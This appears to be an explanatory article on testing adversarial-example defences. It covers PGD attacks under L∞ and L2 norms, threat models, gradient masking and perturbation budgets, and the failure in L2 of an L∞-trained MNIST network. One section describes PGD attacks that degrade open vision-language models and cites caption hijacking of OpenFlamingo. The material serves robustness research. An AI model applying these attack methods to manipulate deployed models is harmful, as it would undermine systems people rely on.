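# Testing Defences Against Adversarial Examples: PGD Attacks in the L∞ and L2 Norms, Attacker Access, and Classifiers That Can Reject

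## What a robustness test measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as ship, frog or lorry for photographs, or spam and not spam for emails. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. On images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the network's output most. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them. A robustness test is meant to show whether a defence works. The tester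 attacks the defended classifier and counts the inputs that it still labels correctly.

### From confidence scores to worst-case error

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is 3,072 numbers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) write Z(x) for the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for an image x, one per class. A final step called softmax converts these into F(x), confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add to 1. The label C(x) is the class with the highest score. If a photograph of a frog gets 0.7 for "frog" and 0.2 for "ship", the label is "frog", and an attacker has to change the image's numbers until another class has the highest score.

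"Within a stated limit" needs a measure of distance and a number. The number is the perturbation budget, ε. The distance is usually the L∞ norm (the largest change to any single input value) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes over all of them). With both fixed, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, define the worst-case loss of a model f:

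$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

For each test image x with true label y, the expression takes the highest loss L that the model incurs on any image x' whose distance from x, written 𝒟, is within the budget. It then averages these losses over the test images. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average is the worst-case error, which is the share of test images for which the model mislabels at least one allowed x'. The unchanged image is itself allowed, so worst-case error can never be lower than ordinary error.

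The same guide gives an alternative measure that needs no fixed budget, the average distance from a test image to its nearest adversarial example. This measure has the same difficulty, because finding the nearest example also requires searching over all possible changes.

### Why testers settle for a bound

The average in the formula is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand test images, but the maximum is hard to find. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget that lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale leaves 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidate images. Random sampling can test only a tiny fraction of them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

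Cleverer exact methods, called verification, work by proving that no allowed change succeeds. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, this problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a verifier that always reaches an answer therefore needs exponential search in the worst case, while a faster one solves a relaxed version of the problem and must sometimes leave the question open. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification stays hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification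 Easy* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier is fast for every starting network, even when its running time is averaged over small random changes to the network's weights.

These theorems concern the worst networks, and a particular network may be easier to verify. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes how exact verification of medium-size networks was fast when their training suited the verifier and much slower otherwise. It also mentions that Reluplex, an early solver, could take several hours on one example for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Tools have improved since, but NIST still lists scale and the computation required among the limits of formal verification.

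Testers therefore estimate the worst-case error by attacking the model, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input and returns it to the allowed set after each one. Any attack produces only one of the many allowed changed images for each test image, so the error it finds can equal or fall below the worst-case error but never exceed it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the difference between the two errors the model's *obscurity* to that attack.

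Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 clean images right (images no attacker has changed), and allowed changes could make it misclassify 55 of those 95. Its true robust accuracy is 40%. An attack that succeeds on only 20 of the 55 gives a reported robust accuracy of 75%, because it misses the other 35. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave that bound far too high. For one ImageNet defence, a denoiser that cleans images before classification, Uesato and colleagues measured 75% under the original style of attack and 0% under their own.

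A robustness test should therefore combine the results of all its attacks. If one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 20 and another on images 11 to 30, the classifier is wrong on 30 images, though each attack alone shows only 20. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to take the worst result for each image across all attacks, instead of comparing the attacks' averages.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend checks that can expose a failing attack even when the true maximum is unknown. A larger budget contains every change that a smaller one allows, so attack success must not drop as ε grows. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it does, the attack had not finished. With no limit, every attack should reach 100% success, since it could replace the image with one from another class. At an L∞ budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image plain grey,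 so no classifier can beat guessing, and a higher reported accuracy means the attack is broken. An evaluation can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, and they describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

### The threat model

A robust accuracy of 60% means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender's claim needs a threat model to be falsifiable, because without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or any trivial experiment could.

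The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and may not care about the reverse.

The attacker's capabilities are mostly the budget, which covers the norm, the size of ε, and whether the attacker can set pixel values directly. A claim of robustness to L2 changes of norm up to 1.5 covers only those changes. If somebody finds adversarial examples using changes with an L∞ norm below 0.1, Carlini and colleagues count that as useful research but not as a break of the defence.

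Norm limits represent real attackers poorly, as the same guide acknowledges. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. Carlini and colleagues defend the norm-limited test because it is precise enough to support careful work, and because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing the test does not show that a classifier will withstand those conditions, so a good score under an L∞ limit is not evidence of robustness to blurring.

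### Parameters and awareness

The attacker's knowledge causes the most confusion, because the word covers two things. One is access to the network's parameters, the numbers it has learned, which an attacker needs to compute gradients directly. The other is knowing that the defence is there and targeting it. An attacker can have either without the other.

On access, Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, speak of open-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the target model, and closed-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the parameters. Most of the literature says "white-box" and "black-box" for the same pair. A closed-box attacker can train a surrogate model on the same task, attack that, and submit the results to the target (a transfer attack), or can send inputs to the target and let its scores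 or final labels guide the search (a query attack). On awareness, an attack designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at all its parts is adaptive, and one that ignores the defence is oblivious. Crossing the two gives four kinds of test:

| | Oblivious: ignores the defence | Adaptive: aims at the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-box: has the parameters** | Follows gradients of the bare classifier, then submits the result to the defended system | Follows gradients through classifier and defence together, with a loss that rewards fooling both |
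| **Closed-box: lacks the parameters** | Crafts examples on an ordinary surrogate and submits them | Builds the same kind of defence into the surrogate, or designs its queries around the defence |

Carlini and Wagner studied detectors of adversarial inputs using three attackers that fit this grid. The perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detector and its parameters, so it is open-box and adaptive. The limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector is in place but does not have the trained detector, so its attack is adaptive and closed-box with respect to the detector. If the classifier is a separate model, this attacker still has the classifier's parameters. The zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier alone, unaware that a detector exists. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states that this attacker has the classifier's parameters,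 which puts it in the upper left cell, open-box and oblivious. This case misleads people because a paper can truthfully report a "white-box attack" that did not target the defence.

Other papers use terms such as "black-box" loosely, so a reader has to check the meaning each time. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) applies "black-box" to an adversary who is unaware of the defence, while Uesato and colleagues use "oblivious" as a synonym for "black-box" to describe an adversary's access rather than awareness. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) lists knowledge of the model and knowledge of the detector separately. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, go further and split an attacker's information into four categories (model, data, training and defence), with grades inside each. Under "model", for instance, an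 attacker might have the parameters, only the architecture, or only the right to see scores or labels.

The current edition of the US taxonomy, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), keeps the terms white-box, black-box and gray-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and NIST adds that this definition includes adaptive attacks, in which the tester explicitly tracks knowledge of the defences. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be allowed to send queries, and gray-box covers everything between. These definitions combine awareness of the defence with access to the system, so the taxonomy has no name for an open-box attacker who ignores the defence.

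Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know about the defence. Surviving such an attacker is the bare minimum. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of the attacks made without knowledge of it but none of those designed to evade it. Carlini and colleagues prefer to test against an open-box, adaptive attacker, who can do anything that an attacker with less access or knowledge can. A closed-box attack should therefore never beat a well-made open-box one. If it does, the likely cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

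Closed-box tests can still be worth running. Fentham and colleagues call the setting more realistic, and NIST regards these black-box attacks as the most practical. A company that runs a spam filter on its own servers may reasonably want to know how well the filter holds up against people who can only send it email. But the result holds only while the filter's parameters stay private, whereas robustness to an open-box attacker would carry over to a closed-box one.

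### What a defender may keep secret

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how the system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle after an essay of 1883. An encryption method, for example, can be public as long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle even to closed-box threat models. A defender may assume that the attacker lacks some particular piece of information, but not that the defence's algorithm will stay secret.

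In their account, a secret counts as a key only if it is easy to replace when it leaks and cannot be extracted by querying the system. Fresh randomness for every input qualifies, provided the attacker knows the distribution it is drawn from. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output of the network does not qualify, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting that from the observed output.

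Trained parameters do poorly by the same standard. Replacing them means retraining the network. NIST lists model extraction, in which an attacker recovers information about a model through queries, among the known attacks, and a transfer attack does not need the parameters at all.

### Classifiers that may decline to answer

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, some have a reject option, which lets them decline to label an input, typically when their confidence is low, and pass it to a person or a slower system. A test then reports the correct, rejected and incorrect rates, which add to 100%. An ordinary classifier rejects nothing, so its robust accuracy determines its incorrect rate. With a reject option, a classifier that labels 60% of inputs correctly under attack could reject the other 40% or mislabel them all. The attacker's goal also changes, because a changed image counts as an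 error only if the classifier both accepts and mislabels it. A classifier that rejected everything would have an incorrect rate of zero under any attack, so Carlini and colleagues ask the designers of defences with a reject option to show how much the rejections reduce accuracy on clean data.

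## How PGD works under each norm and what a budget allows

PGD changes an image in small steps, each chosen to raise the classifier's loss. For image classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the network's confidence score for the true label. A photograph of a frog that scores 0.7 for "frog" has a loss of 0.36. If changes to its pixels lower that score to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61, and another class has probably overtaken "frog". PGD keeps the network's parameters fixed, whereas training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the same loss.

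### The attack step by step

The attacker starts with a test image x, its true label y, a norm, a budget ε and a step size α. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

1. Add a random change that stays within the budget. Under L∞, each input value moves by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is a list of numbers, one per input value (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), and each gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. One backward pass through the network produces them all.
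3. Move the image by α in the direction that raises the loss fastest for the chosen norm.
4. Measure the total change from the original x. If it exceeds ε, replace it with the nearest change that does not. This is the projection.
5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than full intensity.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.
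7. Return to step 1 with a new random start, several times over. Count the image as misclassified if any of the runs produced a wrong label.

Only steps 1, 3 and 4 depend on the norm. Write δ for the total change so far and g for the gradient. The L∞ update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

and the L2 update is

$$u=\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad \delta \leftarrow u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert u\rVert_2}\right)$$

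Under L∞, the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves up or down by exactly α. The attacker then clips each value's total change to the range from −ε to ε. Under L2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length and multiplies by α, so the step has length α, then scales the total change down to length ε if it is longer than that. Neither step depends on the gradient's size, which can be tiny when a network is very confident, but both updates stall if the gradient is exactly zero. Clipping to valid pixel values only moves a value back towards the original image, so it cannot push the change over budget.

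Two older attacks are simpler versions of the L∞ update. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε from the original image. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps but skips the random start. Carlini and colleagues warn testers against relying on FGSM alone, because its inventors designed it to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to be a strong attack.

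### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two values, and the score for the correct class is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 3.5. The attacker wants to lower the score with a budget of ε = 0.1.

Under L∞, each value may fall by up to 0.1. The attacker's best image is (0.4, 0.4), which lowers the score by 0.7, to 2.8. This drop equals ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × (3 + 4).

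Under L2, the change can have a length of at most 0.1. The attacker lowers the score most by moving directly against the weights, so the change is (−0.06, −0.08). The score falls by 0.5, which is ε times the weights' length of 5, to 3.0. The L∞ attacker's change of (−0.1, −0.1) has a length of about 0.14, which is over the L2 budget.

An attacker could also shrink the equal change until it fits the L2 budget. The resulting change, (−0.071, −0.071), lowers the score by 0.495, almost as much as the best L2 change. With weights of 1 and 10, however, it would lower the score by nearly a quarter less than the best L2 change. Real gradients are far more uneven than (3, 4), so an L2 attack needs its own step.

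The projection step also differs between the norms. Suppose ε = 0.25 and the total change has grown to (0.3, 0.4). Under L∞, the attacker limits each value to 0.25 separately, which gives (0.25, 0.25) and changes the direction. Under L2, the change has length 0.5, twice the budget, so the attacker halves it to (0.15, 0.20), which keeps the direction.

On a full-size image, an L∞ step moves nearly every value by the same amount, however sensitive the network is to it. After enough steps, most values are at or near the edge of their allowed range, and the change looks like faint noise across the whole picture. An L2 step moves each value in proportion to its gradient. A pixel with ten times the gradient of its neighbour moves ten times as far, so the change is concentrated where the network is most sensitive.

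### Converting between the norms

An L∞ budget of ε allows any change within a cube that has one dimension per input value, and an L2 budget allows any change within a ball. For d input values, the distance from the cube's centre to a corner is ε√d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so a corner at ε = 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values, so a corner has an L2 length of 28ε.

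| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget | 8/255 | 0.3 |
| L2 length of a change that uses all of it | 1.74 | 8.4 |
| L2 budget | 0.5 | 4 |
| Change per value if spread evenly | 2.3/255 | 0.14 |
| Most that one value can change under the L2 budget | 127.5/255 | 1 (black to white) |

The perturbations allowed by the CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 overlap, but neither set contains the other. An L∞ attacker can change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, and changing them all by that much gives an L2 norm more than three times the L2 budget, while an L2 attacker can change a single value by 127 steps. On MNIST, an L2 budget of 4 is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white.

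The conversions also show the most that robustness in one norm can guarantee in the other. If no L∞ change of up to 8/255 fools a classifier on an image, that guarantees only that no L2 change of up to 0.031 does. Robustness to every L2 change of up to 0.5 guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. Both guarantees are well below the usual budgets, so a defender who claims robustness in both norms has to test in both.

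L2 budgets do not carry over between image sizes either. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so a corner at 8/255 has L2 length 12.2. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) divided the L2 length by √d for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, because the defences they tested there took inputs of different sizes. Their ImageNet budget was the square root of 0.001, a typical change of about 8/255 per value. Their CIFAR-10 budget was an ordinary L2 length of 1.0, or about 4.6/255 per value.

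### Pixel scales and the usual budgets

A budget can only be interpreted if its pixel scale is known. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on a 0–1 scale, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on a 0–255 scale. The MNIST budget is the larger one, since 0.3 is equivalent to 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. L2 budgets convert in the same way, so an L2 budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale becomes 127.5 on the 0–255 scale.

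Many networks also standardise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 and a tester applies a budget of 8/255 after the division, the budget on the pixels is only 2/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives 90% accuracy under L∞ changes with ε = 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access, as an example of a complete claim. A reader still has to infer that the pixels are on a 0–1 scale, because 0.031 is roughly 8/255.

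The usual budgets are conventions. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed set to capture images that look alike to a person, and used the L∞ limit as a practical approximation. Others kept their CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The two strongest CIFAR-10 defences that Dong and colleagues tested were trained at 8/255, while three of the eight ImageNet defences were designed for 16/255. The budget for MNIST can be much larger because its digits are mostly pure black and white. A change of 0.3 raises a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lowers a white one from 1 to at least 0.7, so rounding would undo it.

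*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) gives a more explicit procedure for setting budgets, meant for many kinds of image change. The lower limit is the largest budget at which a network trained against the attack is still about as accurate on clean data as an ordinary network. The upper limit is the budget at which such a network drops below 25% accuracy or the images start to confuse people, whichever comes first. The test covers the range between these limits by doubling the budget at each step. This ties the budget to something observable, although the upper limit partly depends on how good the trained networks of the day are.

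### Budgets that destroy the label

All of these tests rely on the perturbation leaving the true label unchanged. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit under L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest MNIST image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker with an L2 budget of 9 could therefore turn at least half of the digits into genuine examples of another digit, and a classifier that reported the new digit would be right. Mądry and colleagues show MNIST examples made with an L2 limit of only 4 and judge that people would misread these too.

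Above such a budget, a wrong label no longer shows a fault in the classifier, but high accuracy shows a fault in the attack. Mądry and colleagues found an example in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7, more than enough to turn every image plain grey. That paper had tested only with FGSM.

### Accuracy against budget

Worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. For each test image, the highest loss under the larger budget is therefore at least as high as under the smaller one.

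At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey picture, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. At a budget of 1, accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

These facts hold for the true maximum, which PGD only approximates, so measured accuracy can rise with the budget. When it does, the attack has missed adversarial examples. Suppose a tester allows ten steps of 2/255 at every budget. At 8/255, the attack can move a value by up to 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255. At 64/255, the range is 128/255 wide, and the attack ends not far from its random start. The result may be little better than random noise, and measured accuracy goes up.

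A tester can correct the curve by carrying examples forward, since an image that fooled the classifier at 4/255 is still a valid example at 8/255 and beyond. Checking the raw curve first is useful because the correction hides evidence that the attack missed valid examples at larger budgets.

Dong and colleagues built their benchmark around such curves. They ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and plotted accuracy against the budget instead of reporting it at one point. For attacks like BIM, they used binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each image, then counted how many images had a smallest budget below each ε. This is efficient, but because it records only one minimum per image, the curve can never rise and so cannot reveal an attack that fails the nested-budget check.

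The main finding concerned two networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network trains on new adversarial examples generated as it learns. Dong and colleagues call one PGD-AT, after the method of Mądry and colleagues. The other, TRADES, is a later variant.

| L∞ budget, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| 8/255, BIM with 20 steps | 48.3% | 56.8% |
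| 0.05 (about 13/255) | lower | higher |
| 0.15 (about 38/255) | higher | lower |

The order changes twice. Dong and colleagues conclude that comparing defences at one chosen budget cannot establish that one is better than another, and they urge researchers to publish the curves. The crossing near zero matters in practice because someone who expects few attacks may prefer the network with the better clean accuracy. The crossing at the high end matters less, since a budget of 0.15 is close to the 0.2 at which most CIFAR-10 images stop being recognisable.

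They also plotted accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of steps or queries. On this view, a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps is more resistant than one that falls to zero after 10, because it takes more work to break, though both have the same worst-case accuracy. Carlini and colleagues doubt that the extra work protects anyone who faces an open-box attacker, since few realistic attackers can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The curve is more useful for showing whether an attack had finished. If accuracy is still falling at the right-hand edge, the attack was stopped too early.

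### Steps, step size and restarts

Stopping an attack too early can make a weak defence look strong. Dong and colleagues tested PGD-AT and ADP, an ensemble of three networks trained to give diverse predictions. Both kept 56.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM at 8/255, but under 20 steps of BIM, PGD-AT fell to 48.3% and ADP to 12.2%. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% under FGSM, above its 90.3% on clean data, but 0.0% after seven steps of PGD. The score above clean accuracy was already a sign that FGSM was a poor test of this network, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

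The number of steps an attack needs depends on the step size and the budget. For budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues say that open-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though they know of a case that needed a million.

The step size α can be too small or too large. If α times the number of steps is less than ε, an attack that starts at the original image cannot reach the edge of the allowed set. An attack from a random start may need to cross the full width, 2ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, enough to change a pixel value by 0.4, but the allowed range is 0.6 wide. Dong and colleagues set α to 0.15ε and took 20 steps in their open-box tests, so the attack could travel 3ε whatever the budget.

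When the step size α is too large, an L∞ attack jumps between opposite edges of the range and skips the values in between. Plotting the loss for a single image reveals this problem. The loss should improve for the attacker at most steps, and if it swings up and down instead, Carlini and colleagues advise a smaller step. Some later attacks adjust the step size automatically or replace the cross-entropy with another loss.

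Restarts matter because the loss has many separate peaks, and each run climbs a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The peaks it reached were far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find.

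Even so, restarts changed the accuracy they measured. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, they report:

| | 1 run per image | 20 runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The error rate rises from 6.8% to 10.7% with no change to the network or the budget. This is compatible with the closely grouped losses, because an image near the boundary between two labels needs only a slightly higher loss to be misclassified, and one run in 20 may reach it. Carlini and colleagues mention that ten random starts have worked in earlier studies.

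A tester has to combine the results of restarts image by image, as with different attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling and warns that reporting only the most successful attack can understate the true error by almost 100 percentage points. For example, if 100 runs each fool the classifier on a different 1% of the images, the error is 1% for each run but 100% for all the runs combined.

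A thorough test of 10,000 images, with 20 runs of 100 steps on each, needs 20 million gradient computations, although the tester can save some by dropping images once they have fooled the classifier. For very large models, the amount of computation needed affects how the whole evaluation is designed.

### PGD on a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. PGD works on it in the same way, computing the loss on the words of the reply and the gradient with respect to the pixels. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two such models whose parameters are public, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions about photographs from VQA v2, a standard test, and changed only the photographs. Their L∞ budgets ran from 2/255 to 255/255, with 5 steps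 at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

| L∞ budget | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues found that both models lose accuracy even at 2/255, a change that is hard to see. This finding holds because a better attack could only increase the losses. The table does not support their other conclusion, that Llama 3.2 Vision's smaller drop shows it is the more robust model, for which they suggest its design and larger training set as possible reasons. Llama's accuracy rises from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, so the attack fails the nested-budget check. If both budgets were tested on the same 500 questions, as the identical clean score suggests, the attack at 128/255 missed successful adversarial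 examples for at least 22 of them.

The largest budgets in the table have the same problem. At 128/255 the attacker can replace any photograph with plain grey, and at 255/255 with any other picture, yet LLaVA still answers 51.4% of the questions correctly. Some answers should still be marked correct, since a model can guess that a banana is yellow without seeing it, and the marking accepted any answer that contained the expected one or formed part of it. Running the models on grey images would have shown how many. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 51.4% is due to guessing and how much to a weak attack.

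Llama's low starting point complicates the comparison further. Meta reports 75.2% for it on the full test, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own setup, such as the format of the prompts. They also acknowledge that the amount of computation required kept them from exploring step sizes and step counts thoroughly. Stronger attacks on similar models suggest that this mattered. In one that they review, changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model.

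## A network trained for L∞ and tested in L2

Mądry and colleagues trained a small MNIST network to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. It is the best-studied case of a defence that resists attacks in one norm and fails in another. The network stayed accurate when outsiders attacked it in L∞. Other attacks showed that its L2 accuracy was barely better than an undefended network's, although it had looked good under PGD.

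### Training against the attack

Adversarial training, the method behind this network, has a compact mathematical statement:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and 𝒮 for the set of allowed changes, which are all those with an L∞ norm of at most 0.3. The expression after the minimum is the worst-case loss. A tester tries to find this loss by attacking the network, and the trainer looks for parameters that minimise it.

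In practice, the trainer runs PGD once on each batch of training images, changing every image to raise the loss under the current parameters. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images, and runs PGD on the next batch against the updated network.

Training the network to classify one changed image correctly might make a different change more damaging. Mądry and colleagues address this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. They interpret it to mean that, if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, a small step that lowers the loss on the worst image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but in practice they found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. The method also needs a large enough network, since the smallest ones they trained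 this way gave every image the same label.

The final MNIST network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and one large fully connected layer. It labels 98.8% of clean digits correctly and kept 89.3% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 under the strongest PGD test, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. A network with the same architecture trained only on clean images drops to 6.4% under single-step FGSM. Mądry and colleagues published the adversarially trained network and invited others to attack it. The best outside attack listed in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) reduced its accuracy only to 88.4%.

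### Two answers in L2

Mądry and colleagues trained the network only against L∞ changes, but they also attacked it with PGD in L2. They reported that it kept "quite good accuracy" even at a budget of 4.5. They judged that people would misread some digits at a budget of only 4, so this accuracy was already a sign that the attack was weak.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran ten L2 attacks on the published network. At a budget of 1.5, the iterative gradient attack left 88% accuracy and the Boundary Attack left 37%. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's predicted labels. It starts from an image the network gets wrong and moves towards the original while the label stays wrong. Taking the most successful attack for each image left 35% accuracy.

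Schott and colleagues also measured the median distance to an adversarial example, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. They found 1.4 for the L∞-trained network and 1.1 for an undefended one, whereas the curve Mądry and colleagues had published showed a distance above 5 for the trained network. Schott and colleagues describe the two networks as equally vulnerable in L2, which slightly overstates their result, because the undefended network kept only 8% accuracy at a budget of 1.5.

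As a check, they repeated the gradient attack with gradients estimated numerically from small changes to the input, and accuracy was still 88%. This suggests that the software was computing the gradient correctly, but that the gradient was a poor guide to finding adversarial examples.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained their own copy of the network and compared it with one trained on L2 attacks. They ran PGD on 1,000 test images with an L2 budget of 2, using 100 steps and 40 restarts.

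| Network | L2 PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Trained on L∞ attacks | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Trained on L2 attacks | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Under PGD alone, the network trained for L∞ resists L2 changes better than the network trained for L2. Under the combined attacks, the L2-trained network does better, by 60 percentage points. PGD missed adversarial examples on the L∞-trained network for 668 of the 1,000 images. On the other two networks, the Boundary Attack is weaker than PGD, as expected of a closed-box attack, so its success on the L∞-trained network is a clear sign of gradient masking.

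### Filters that hide the gradient

The explanation starts from something that Mądry and colleagues had seen in the network's first layer. Only three of its 32 filters do anything substantial, and each of these has a single non-zero weight, so it merely rescales the image and cuts off everything below a threshold. In one of the published networks, Tramèr and Boneh give the three filters as approximately

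$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86(x-0.7))$$

where x is the value of one pixel. The thresholds sit exactly where the training budget ends, so an L∞ change of up to 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel across either of them.

An L2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. A budget of 2 is enough to raise six black pixels to 0.8, and the second filter's output at each of them then rises from 0 to 0.67. But PGD chooses pixels using the gradient at the starting image. Moving a black pixel from 0 to 0.01 changes none of the three filters' outputs, so the gradient through them is zero and carries no information about what happens beyond 0.3. PGD follows the remaining gradient, which comes from the other, nearly empty filters and from pixels that are already bright.

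Restarts do not help much either. A random change of length 2, spread over 784 pixels, moves a typical pixel by only about 0.07.

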